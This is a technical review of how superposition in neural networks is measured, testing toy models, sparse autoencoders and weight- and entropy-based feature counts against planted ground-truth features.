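# Testing measures of superposition on networks whose true features are known

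## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and how features are planted

In a neural network, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input ("this text is in French", "the picture contains a dog") that the network represents as a direction in the layer's activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit's output, so a layer of 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents 300 features, some of their directions must overlap.

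The idea of superposition comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute and how. Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, and superposition would explain why. It would also make the number of units in a layer a poor guide to the number of features there. Several methods are now meant to estimate the number of features, but nobody knows the correct count for a real language model, so researchers test the methods on cases with planted features. They either set the direction and activity of every feature themselves or design the case so that they can read both off exactly. They then run the method and compare its results with the known features.

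### Features as directions, and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that most later work uses. On a given input each feature i has a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and the feature has a fixed direction wᵢ. The activation vector h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Wf

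The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. The activations must be linear in the feature values, but each value fᵢ can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the input.

The simplest way to read feature i back is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the result into two parts:

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ

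The term on the left is the signal. The sum on the right is interference, the error from picking up other features whose directions overlap with the one being read. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the sum is zero.

Overlap causes little interference when features are sparse. A feature's sparsity is the probability that it is zero on a given input, and only features that are active on the same input can interfere with each other. If 3 features out of 300 are active, the other 297 contribute nothing to the sum. A nonlinear readout reduces interference further. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it removes negative interference. Adding a small negative bias before the ReLU also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the real signals a little. High-dimensional spaces can also fit many features with little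 overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that keeping every pair of directions well apart does not guarantee that sums of them can be read back.

For this reason, Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Every feature's direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder (any function from h back to feature values) must recover every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a stated tolerance ε. R² is the share of the variance in a feature's value that the decoder reproduces. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

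The overlap condition distinguishes superposition from mixing, since the two are often confused. If two features lie along the two units of a small layer and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. The features are then mixed but not in superposition, because their directions are still perpendicular and the rotation has lost no information. The recovery condition excludes directions that can be defined mathematically but that no decoder could use. Shi and colleagues add that a set with fewer features than dimensions can satisfy both conditions, so showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the readable ones.

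### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is independently on (value 1) with probability p and off (value 0) otherwise. The features have directions +1 and −1, so the value of the shared dimension is h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

If both features are off, h is 0 and the decoder correctly reads two zeros. If only the first is on, h is 1; if only the second, h is −1; the decoder gets both cases right. If both are on, they cancel, h is 0 again, and the decoder misses both. This is its only mistake. It happens with probability p² and costs a squared error of 1 on each feature. Since the variance of each feature is p(1 − p),

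R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that both features are on | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| R² of each feature, ReLU decoder | 0.947 | 0.571 |
| R² of each feature, best linear decoder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total squared error when the features share the dimension (ReLU decoder) | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Total squared error when one feature gets the dimension and the other is guessed at its mean | 0.0475 | 0.21 |

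When each feature is active with probability p = 0.05, sharing a dimension causes almost no error. At p = 0.3 sharing is only slightly better than dropping a feature, and above p = 1/3 it is worse. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 no matter how rare the features are, so a mediocre score from a linear readout is poor evidence that a feature is missing.

The weights and directions are the same in both columns of the table. If the required R² is 0.9, the layer represents two features in one dimension when p = 0.05 and neither when p = 0.3. A count of represented features is therefore meaningful only if the required accuracy and the input distribution are stated.

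Three features in a plane behave similarly. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has an inner product of −1/2. When one feature is active with value t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the output is exactly right. When two are active at t, each reads as t/2. When all three are active at t, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

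### Sparse autoencoders

The decoders above use directions that the experimenter already has. An experimenter who has only a trained network's activations must first find the directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input, that learns to reconstruct activations using only a few of its hidden units, called latents, at a time.

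The encoder turns an activation h into latent values, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ is a ReLU or a relative of it that sets most values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. (The names can mislead. It is the SAE's encoder that reads off feature values, the job that the decoder had in the two-feature example.) Training minimises a loss of the form

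‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

in which the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Two numbers usually describe the outcome: L0, the average number of latents active on one input, and explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

No term in this loss compares the dictionary with the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fundamental premise of the method that good reconstruction from few latents will align the learned directions with the true ones. Planting known features in a network makes it possible to test that premise.

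The main variants differ mostly in how they keep the code sparse:

- L1 SAEs, the original kind, penalise the sum of the latent values.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latent values on each input, set the rest to zero and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so that one input can use more latents than another.
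- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate threshold for each latent, zero any value below it, and penalise the number of active latents directly.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which has to rebuild the activations on its own, and this pushes general features into the earliest latents.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder and choose latents one at a time, each time taking the direction that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting its contribution.

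Most of the later designs address a defect of the L1 penalty, which favours small latent values as well as few active latents, so even a latent that fires correctly comes out too weak. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage by holding fixed which latents were active and refitting only their values. Refitting raised the values by 22.5 per cent in an L1 SAE and changed them by 0.05 per cent in a TopK SAE. The L1 penalty can also fall without the latents becoming sparser, because halving every latent value and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual fix is to hold the decoder columns at unit length.

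### Planting features by training a small network

Elhage and colleagues built the first of the two standard kinds of test case. The input is a list of n feature values. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wf,  f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

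Training adjusts W and b to minimise Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)², summed over inputs, where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i. The same matrix W both encodes and decodes the features, so the direction of feature i is unambiguously column i of W, which the experimenter can read after training.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are dense, but begins to store more than m as sparsity rises. In a run with 20 features and 5 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues saw features first pair up in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example, and then settle into other shapes. Training can leave a feature with a column of W close to zero, a direction shared with other features, or a dimension of its own.

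The experimenter sets the planted count, which is the number of features in the generator that makes the data, but training determines how many of them the network keeps. Bal trained a network with 32 features, 8 dimensions and a sparsity of 0.95, with each feature a tenth less important than the one before. Training removed the 10 least important features from W and kept the other 22, although the code didn't specify which ones to drop.

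A network may represent only some of its features even when all are equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, gave all 10,000 features the same importance and frequency, with 50 active on an average input. In narrow layers, the features still split into two groups, one with directions of roughly equal and substantial length and one with directions of almost no length. As the layer widened, more features joined the represented group, until at a critical width it included all of them. Guo and colleagues explain the split by noting that a dropped feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while a represented feature adds loss through interference, which shrinks as the layer widens. From this they derive a critical width that grows roughly as E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. Below that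 width, an estimate of 10,000 would match the number of features in the generated data but exceed the number the network represents.

Rare features appear in few training batches, so a network learns them slowly, and one stopped too early can look as if it were in superposition. Bal saw this with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 steps at a sparsity of 0.99, about 82 per cent of the features seemed to share dimensions, but none did after 8,000 steps. When layers are very narrow, training often settles on a poor arrangement of features. In their two-dimensional experiments, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

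Independent uniform values are also very different from real data. Prieto and colleagues kept the network and replaced the input. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words, and recorded which of them occurred in each chunk of text. The features are therefore words, all known to the experimenter, and they occur together as they do in actual writing.

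A trained bottleneck is the right test case for checking whether an estimator tracks the features a network represents rather than those in the data. It is less suited to posing a problem of exact difficulty, because the experimenter can't set the number of represented features in advance. They choose the width, sparsity and importance, train the network, and then work out from W how many features it represents. It is also unclear how far the results carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometric shapes in their networks might be partly a quirk of the set-up.

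### Planting features by sampling activations

The other kind of test case leaves out the network altogether and manufactures the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, which presents a large benchmark of this type, give the general recipe:

1. Draw N random directions of unit length in a space of D dimensions and, if desired, push them apart to reduce their overlap.
2. Give each feature a firing probability and a typical strength.
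3. For each sample, draw which features fire, and draw a value for each one that does.
4. Multiply each active direction by its value, add the results together, and add a constant bias vector if desired.

The third step can be made more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make features fire together by drawing correlated Gaussian numbers and letting each feature fire when its number exceeds a threshold. They make one feature a special case of another, as "golden retriever" is of "dog", by switching off the specific feature whenever the general one is off.

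Korznikov and colleagues used a plainer version, with 3,200 directions drawn at random in 100 dimensions. In the simpler of their two settings, each feature fired independently with probability 0.00625, so 20 were active on average. The values followed a log-normal distribution centred near 1. The inner product of two random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, so with 20 features active, the interference on a single readout is roughly half a typical feature value. Spacing the directions better would hardly reduce this interference, because by a bound that Shi and colleagues review, no arrangement of 3,200 unit directions in 100 dimensions has a root-mean-square overlap below 0.098.

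Each planted direction enters the activation at full strength whenever its feature fires, so no feature is lost, and the experimenter has a complete record of which features fired and how strongly. If an SAE trained on these activations misses a feature, the miss can't be explained by the network having discarded it. The experimenter can also change one property, such as the correlations between features, while holding everything else fixed. Because samples take so little compute to generate, experiments can run at a scale that trained toy networks rarely approach.

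Sampled activations cannot show which features a network would keep or how it would arrange them. The feature directions are assumed to be random, and no later layer has to use the activations, so nothing ensures that all the features can be read to a given accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when every feature is a single direction has little chance of working on a language model, where features may not be single directions. Passing proves much less because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows what number of features, what correlations or what degree of overlap would make the synthetic data resemble a real model.

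### Why the answers have to be known

In a trained language model, researchers can record h for as many inputs as their budget allows, but they don't know W, the feature values or the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) note in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that measures computed directly from W therefore can't be used. Researchers instead estimate the features from activations, mostly with SAEs.

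It is hard to tell a good estimate from a bad one without known features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language-model activations with some of the SAEs' parts frozen at random values or held close to them. On an automated test of how interpretable the latents are, these SAEs scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Evidently, a dictionary can score high on that test even if it has learned very little about the feature directions.

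The number of latents does not determine the number of features either, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size before training. One SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from 2024, had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million ever became active. Shi and colleagues cite these figures. They also cite a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that many latents probably overlap and that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that the model has 30 million features.

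## Which number is the true one, and measures computed from known weights

Even when an experimenter has planted every feature, the question of how many features a layer has can have three correct answers.

The planted count includes every feature in the generator, while the represented count includes only those that the trained network keeps and that a decoder can read back to a stated accuracy. The effective count gives more weight to features that are active more often or more strongly. It equals e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy and pᵢ is each feature's share of the total activation over many inputs. If k features have equal shares, the effective count is k, and unequal shares make it smaller. For example, four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective count of about 2.6.

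In Bal's network that dropped 10 of its 32 features, the planted count is 32 and the represented count is at most 22. All 32 features fire equally often and over the same range of values, so the effective count of the planted features is also 32.

The effective count drops when features differ in frequency. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 features perfectly, all equally strong when active, and the i-th most common one fires with a frequency proportional to 1/i, roughly as words do in text. Its effective count is about 180. An estimator that returned 180 would be right about the effective count but too low by a factor of more than five for the represented count. If the layer were 200 units wide, it would be in superposition, with five features per unit, and still have fewer effective features than units. Bereska and colleagues, who use the entropy of autoencoder activations to measure superposition,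 give a similar example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features and only 50 effective ones.

Anyone testing an estimator therefore has to state which count it should match. The three counts are equal if all features have the same frequency and strength and the network keeps every one of them in readable form. In that setting the choice makes no difference, so a success can't show which count the estimator tracks.

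### The packing degree

Shi and colleagues turn the represented count into a measure of superposition that they call the packing degree. Fix a tolerance ε and a class Ψ of permitted decoders, such as all linear ones. Then look for the largest set F of features that meets both the overlap condition and the recovery condition for superposition, with a single decoder from Ψ. The packing degree is the size of that set divided by the layer's width m:

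κ = max |F| / m

The packing degree of an antipodal pair, two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, depends on the decoder. Suppose each feature is on with probability p = 0.05 and ε is 0.1. With the same weights and data, the packing degree is 2 for the ReLU decoder but 0 for linear decoders, whose R² is at most 0.5.

Whether the pair meets the tolerance also depends on the data. With the ReLU decoder, p must be at most ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.09 here. At p = 0.3 no decoder could meet the tolerance, because none can distinguish "both on" from "both off", which limits R² to about 0.64.

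Shi and colleagues show that when n uncorrelated features of equal variance are read linearly from m dimensions, the total squared error is at least (n − m) times the variance of one feature. The features' R² values therefore add up to at most m. If a feature must have an R² of at least 0.9 to count as readable, at most m/0.9 features can count, so the packing degree for linear decoders cannot exceed 1.11. A study that reports several readable features per dimension at this accuracy must be using a nonlinear decoder or correlated features.

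A packing degree above 1 proves superposition, but a value below 1 doesn't rule it out, because the measure counts only features that overlap. In a layer of nine dimensions, for example, eight features might have a dimension each while an antipodal pair shares the ninth. The layer represents ten features, more than its width, but only the pair overlaps, so the packing degree is 2/9. The measure is also sensitive to tiny changes in angle. Two features at right angles in two dimensions are perfectly readable but don't overlap, so their packing degree is 0. If training leaves them off a right angle by one part in a million, it jumps to 1. It is safer to count all the readable features and compare that number with the width.

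The packing degree also doesn't measure whether superposition lowered the error. Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit as the lowest error that any set of perpendicular directions could reach at the same width, minus the error of the actual directions. For the antipodal pair at p = 0.05, the error is 0.0475 with one feature dropped and 0.005 with both kept, so the benefit is about 0.043.

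All of these quantities need a decoder. Finding the best one in a broad class is rarely feasible, so in practice any decoder gives only a lower limit. Many studies instead compute a measure from the weight matrix W alone, without a decoder.

### Total squared weight

The simplest such measure is the squared Frobenius norm of W, the sum of its squared entries. It equals the sum of the squared lengths ‖wᵢ‖² of the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues found that these squared lengths were close to 1 for learned features in their toy networks and close to 0 for the rest, so the sum is roughly the number of learned features. They trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and plotted m/‖W‖², the number of dimensions per learned feature, against sparsity. The curve flattened at 1 and again at 1/2, where the features had formed antipodal pairs.

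Later work often uses the inverse, ‖W‖² divided by the width, as the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) takes any value above 1 as a sign that the network must be using superposition, on the grounds that learned features have roughly unit length. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same ratio but quotes the original measure without the square. Without the square, 25 perpendicular features of unit length in 25 dimensions give 5 dimensions per feature instead of 1.

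The assumption of unit length is reasonable in the toy network, where the same matrix encodes and decodes. The network reconstructs a feature that has a dimension to itself at the right strength only if the feature's squared length is 1. In a network with a separate decoder, nothing fixes the length. Doubling W and halving the decoder quadruples the measure without changing any output. Bereska and colleagues object to this lack of scale invariance, and add that Elhage and colleagues meant the measure only for features of equal importance.

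Even in the toy network, overlap pushes the lengths away from 1. If five directions are evenly spaced in a plane and feature values are 0 or 1, an active feature causes positive interference of 0.309 times the signal in its two nearest neighbours, which a ReLU alone does not remove. A bias of −0.447 removes it if the squared length of each direction is 1.447. The active feature's output is then 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and each neighbour's output is 0.309 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0. This solution is exact whenever a single feature is active, but the measure gives 3.6 features per dimension when the true figure is 2.5. Elhage and colleagues saw their trained pentagons move off the unit circle for this reason.

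The errors need not spoil comparisons between similar networks. Bereska and colleagues computed the measure on 100 toy networks of one size and found a correlation of 0.99 with their reference values, though a correlation would not reveal whether the measure was off by a constant factor. The formula also needs the true W. When they applied it to the weights of SAEs trained on those networks' activations, they got values between 0.1 and 0.7 where they expected 1 to 4, which they attributed to the L1 penalty altering the weights.

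The lengths can also be used to count the features whose directions are longer than a threshold. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* counts a feature as represented if its direction is at least 0.01 long. Bal uses a threshold of 0.1 on the squared length, which is a length of about 0.32. The 0.01 threshold is very lenient, because the toy network's own readout returns a feature of that length at one ten-thousandth of its value.

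Guo and colleagues avoid a threshold by using the participation ratio of the squared lengths:

r = (Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖⁴

If k directions have equal length and the rest are zero, r is exactly k, and rescaling W does not change it. In their networks with 10,000 equal features, r always exceeded the width, even when the network had dropped most of the features. Like the effective count, r gives less weight to shorter directions, so two directions with squared lengths of 1 and 0.1 give r = 1.2. This matters when features differ in frequency, because Guo and colleagues found that the lengths of represented features then differ too. r also does not depend on the angles between directions. A hundred unit directions in a single dimension would give r = 100, although no decoder could read them all.

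### Feature dimensionality and capacity

Elhage and colleagues introduced a second measure that does use the angles. It gives the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself, and they call it the feature's dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to unit length. The denominator projects every direction, including wᵢ itself, onto ŵᵢ and adds up the squares. If no other direction overlaps with wᵢ, the denominator equals the numerator and Dᵢ is 1.

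Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

and set it to 0 for a feature with no direction at all. Multiplying the top and bottom of Dᵢ by ‖wᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ, so the two measures are the same, as Shi and colleagues point out. (They also list six other quantities that go by the name of capacity, among them limits on how many messages a layer can distinguish.)

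The table shows the weight-based measures for three simple arrangements, first with all directions of unit length and then with W doubled. The last two rows use a variant of Dᵢ that does not scale wᵢ to unit length.

| | Perpendicular pair, width 2 | Antipodal pair, width 1 | Five directions in a plane, width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| ‖W‖² / width | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
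| ‖W‖² / width, W doubled | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Dᵢ of each feature | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Dᵢ, W doubled | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Sum of Dᵢ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dᵢ without unit scaling | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Dᵢ without unit scaling, W doubled | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/10 |

For n vectors of equal length spread evenly over m dimensions, Dᵢ is m/n. A triangle gives 2/3, a tetrahedron 3/4, and a square antiprism (eight vectors in three dimensions) 3/8. When Elhage and colleagues plotted Dᵢ for every feature in their networks, the points clustered at these fractions.

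Scherlis and colleagues show that Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between feature i's true value and its linear readout h·wᵢ, without a ReLU. This holds when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The 1/2 for an antipodal pair is therefore the same 0.5 that limits the best linear decoder. Dimensionality describes how well a linear readout recovers a feature, and a network with a nonlinear readout may recover it far better.

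This also explains why the values of Dᵢ can never add up to more than the width, m. The plain inner product cannot do better than the best linear decoder, whose R² values add up to at most m. Scherlis and colleagues prove the bound and show that when a network reaches it, the directions fall into groups that are at right angles to one another. Within each group, Dᵢ is proportional to the squared length of wᵢ, so features with shorter directions have smaller Dᵢ.

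Trained toy networks come close to the bound. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that the sum of Dᵢ was approximately equal to the width across 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In a smaller replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), networks of width 5 represented 16 or 17 features and networks of width 20 represented 41 to 46, while the sum of Dᵢ stayed at the width. The sum therefore gives the number of dimensions in use. Finding the number of features requires counting the directions or testing which of them a decoder can read.

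A sum of Dᵢ close to the width is weak evidence that training has arranged the directions well, because random directions can also give one. For n random unit directions in m dimensions, Dᵢ is about m/(m + n − 1). With 160 directions in 20 dimensions, that is 0.112 each, or 17.9 in total, which is about 90 per cent of the maximum.

Scherlis and colleagues also propose an alternative capacity, which first stretches the activation space so that the directions fill it evenly. They suspected, without checking, that it corresponds to the best linear readout instead of the plain inner product. The standard formula for linear regression confirms this. The alternative capacity adds up to the width if and only if W has full rank, whether or not the network is trained, so its total carries no information about learning.

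Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, study how evenly this second quantity, which statisticians call leverage, is spread over the features. They prove that interference under the best linear readout reaches its theoretical minimum exactly when all features have equal leverage. Random directions came within 0.05 per cent of the minimum in all seven of their comparisons. The 40 released weight matrices they examined, 24 of them SAE decoders, were between 0.55 and 20 per cent above it. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model were only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent above it, so Borobia et al. attribute the excess in real dictionaries to what the models had learned. These results suggest that training moves the geometry away from the minimum, whereas researchers had taken low interference as a sign that training finds an efficient geometry. Any such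 claim needs a baseline of equally many random directions of the same width.

### Nearly dropped features and a missing normalisation

Bal prints the formula for feature dimensionality without scaling wᵢ to unit length:

‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The printed version equals Dᵢ divided by ‖wᵢ‖², so the two match only when wᵢ has unit length. Bal's checks on perpendicular features and antipodal pairs use unit-length directions, so they give the correct values. Doubling W cuts the printed version to a quarter of its value.

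The difference is greatest for features that the network has almost dropped. Bal gives the example of two unit vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third vector, (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶), that is too short to be useful. The printed formula gives the third feature a score of 1.0, the same as a feature with its own dimension. The formula by Elhage and colleagues gives it a score of 2 × 10⁻¹², although Bal presents the score of 1.0 as a blind spot of their measure.

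Their version has this problem too, but in fewer cases. A short direction scores exactly 1 if it is at right angles to all the others, as (0, 10⁻⁶) is to (1, 0). This can happen only if the layer has a dimension that no other feature uses, and Scherlis and colleagues note that a nearly zero direction has almost no capacity outside such exceptional cases. Bal's remedy of checking ‖wᵢ‖² alongside Dᵢ works for both formulas.

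### Bal's sweep over sparsity and width

Bal trained toy networks with 20 hidden units and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, at seven sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with three random seeds for each combination. A feature counted as dedicated if its score was above 0.9 and as superposed if its score was between 0.1 and 0.9. A feature with a score below 0.1 counted as dropped if its squared length was also below 0.1, and as "diffusely shared" otherwise.

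The networks with 20 features served as a control, since every feature could have its own dimension. Stopping training too early made about 82 per cent of their features look superposed at a sparsity of 0.99, and about 8 per cent at 0.95. With longer training, every feature had a dedicated dimension in every seed, and the loss was close to zero. We would expect the false reading if the directions had barely moved from their random starting points, because the formula for random directions gives 20 of them in 20 dimensions a score of about 0.51 each, well inside the range for superposition.

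Bal noticed the problem only because the right answer for the control was obvious. With 40 or more features, some superposition is expected at high sparsity, so an under-trained network would not have looked wrong. Anyone who uses a trained toy network as ground truth should therefore check that longer training does not change the representation.

The results for larger numbers of features are harder to accept. The table gives the share of features that Bal classified as dedicated. Its last row gives the largest share that could score above 0.9 under Elhage and colleagues' formula. Since the scores cannot add up to more than 20, at most 22 features can score above 0.9.

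| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 and above | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Largest possible share | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Seven of the entries exceed the possible maximum, and 160 features cannot each have a dimension to themselves when there are only 20. The missing normalisation would produce this result. When features are dense, the network behaves much like a linear compressor, for which WWᵀ is the identity matrix. The sum Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² then equals ‖wᵢ‖², and the printed formula gives 1 for every feature, however short its direction. With the normalisation, the 160 features would score 0.125 on average. The scores cannot support Bal's conclusion from the sweep that superposition sets in at a sparsity of about 0.3 with 40 features and about 0.6 with 80 or 160. The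 control is unaffected because its trained directions have unit length.

With 160 features and a sparsity of 0.99, every feature scored about 0.08, low enough to look dropped. But the mean squared length was about 1.40, more than that of a feature with its own dimension, so training had clearly kept them. Bal describes this as a third regime, in which each feature overlaps slightly with very many others. The missing normalisation accounts for part of the low score here too. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives about 0.11, which is above the cut-off of 0.1 and would put the features in the ordinary superposed class. This corrected score is close to both the 0.125 of a perfectly even arrangement and the 0.112 of random directions, so it does little to identify the arrangement. The total squared weight errs in the opposite direction. It gives 160 × 1.40 / 20 = 11.2 features per dimension, but the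 generator has only 8.

Whether this network represents all 160 features depends on the accuracy required. Bal reports a reconstruction loss of 0.136, summed over the features. Guessing the mean of every feature would give a loss of about 0.53, so the network's own ReLU readout has an average R² of about 0.74, compared with at most 0.125 for a linear decoder. The features are interchangeable in the data and have nearly equal scores, so each is probably close to that average. If the required R² is 0.7, the network represents all 160 features and the packing degree is 8. If it is 0.9, the network's own readout recovers none of them, and the count depends on whether some other decoder can do better.

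## Counting features by the entropy of autoencoder activations

Because nobody knows W for a real network, Bereska and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only a layer's activations. The researcher trains an SAE on these activations and computes the effective number of latents with the entropy formula given earlier for features.

### The calculation

1. Record the activations of a layer of N units on many inputs. In a convolutional network, which applies the same units at every position of an image, each position counts as a separate sample and N is the number of channels.
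2. Train an SAE with D latents on these activations, where D is larger than N. Bereska and colleagues use an L1 SAE whose decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix.
3. Add up each latent's activation over all the samples.
4. Divide each sum by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share pᵢ.
5. Compute F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).
6. Divide by the width to get ψ = F/N, the number of effective features per unit.

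Bereska and colleagues say a layer is in superposition when ψ is above 1. F ranges from 1, when a single latent has all the activation, to D, when all latents have equal shares.

Suppose a layer represents five features equally and the SAE has one latent for each. Every share is 0.2 and F is 5. If the SAE instead splits one feature between two latents, each with half of its activation, there are four shares of 0.2 and two of 0.1, and F rises to 5.74. F is the same whether the two latents fire on different inputs or fire together at half strength. In general, splitting a latent with share p into equal halves multiplies F by 2ᵖ, so an SAE that split all five would give F = 10.

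The usual training loss does little to prevent splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* reports that optimising only for reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse SAEs.

The opposite error is merging. Suppose two of the five features have perpendicular directions and always fire together at the same strength. A single latent pointing midway between them can represent both. When each feature has the value 1, their directions add up to a vector of length √2, so a latent with a unit-length decoder column needs a value of √2 to reproduce it. Its share is √2/(3 + √2), or about 0.32, and the other three latents have about 0.23 each. F is then 3.95, slightly less than the number of latents, four, because their shares are unequal.

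The L1 penalty is lower for the merged latent (√2) than for two separate latents (2). The activations also provide no evidence for separating the pair, because only the sum of the two directions ever occurs. A reader similarly argues, in a comment on the LessWrong post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, that the SAE's training data contain no information about which basis the experimenter chose.

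Splitting and merging can also offset each other in the count. If the SAE merges this pair and splits one of the other three features in half, the split brings F to 4.62, closer to the true count of 5.

### Why activations rather than weights

A latent can have a long decoder column and never fire, so an SAE's weights show what it could represent rather than what it uses. Bereska and colleagues give this as their main reason for working with activations. They sum activation values, rather than counting how often each latent fires, because the L1 penalty applies to the total. They describe that total as a budget for which the latents compete, and argue that a latent's activation is proportional to its marginal contribution to the reconstruction.

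The derivation they print for this contains an error. It has the value of an active latent equal to 1/λ times the projection, onto the latent's direction, of whatever the other latents leave unexplained. Minimising the SAE's loss for a latent with a unit-length direction dᵢ gives

zᵢ = dᵢ·(h − Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼdⱼ) − λ/2

so the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the projection and does not divide it by anything. With λ = 0.1, every active latent loses 0.05. That is 5 per cent of a projection of 1 but half of a projection of 0.1, so weak latents get smaller shares than they should.

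The argument about marginal contributions also fails, because at the minimum a small increase in any active latent would reduce the squared error at the same rate, λ, whatever its value. Summed activation is still a reasonable measure of how much the SAE uses a latent, but there are others. Summed activation gives equal shares to a latent that fires 100 times at 0.1 and one that fires 10 times at 1, whereas summing the squared activations would give the second ten times the share of the first.

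### Why entropy

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. If a few species make up nearly all the animals in a forest, the plain number of species makes it look more diverse than it is. Their solution is a family of effective counts called Hill numbers:

(Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much rare species count. At order 0, every species with a nonzero share counts as one. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponential of the entropy, which is F. At order 2, it becomes 1/Σpᵢ², the participation ratio. Guo and colleagues applied the participation ratio to weights, using each feature's share of the total squared length as pᵢ.

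| Latents in use | Order 0 | Order 1 (F) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with equal shares | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, with one split into equal halves | 6 | 5.74 | 5.56 |
| The same five, with two merged as above | 4 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Five equal latents and 20 stray ones, each with 1 per cent of a main latent's activation | 25 | 6.21 | 5.41 |

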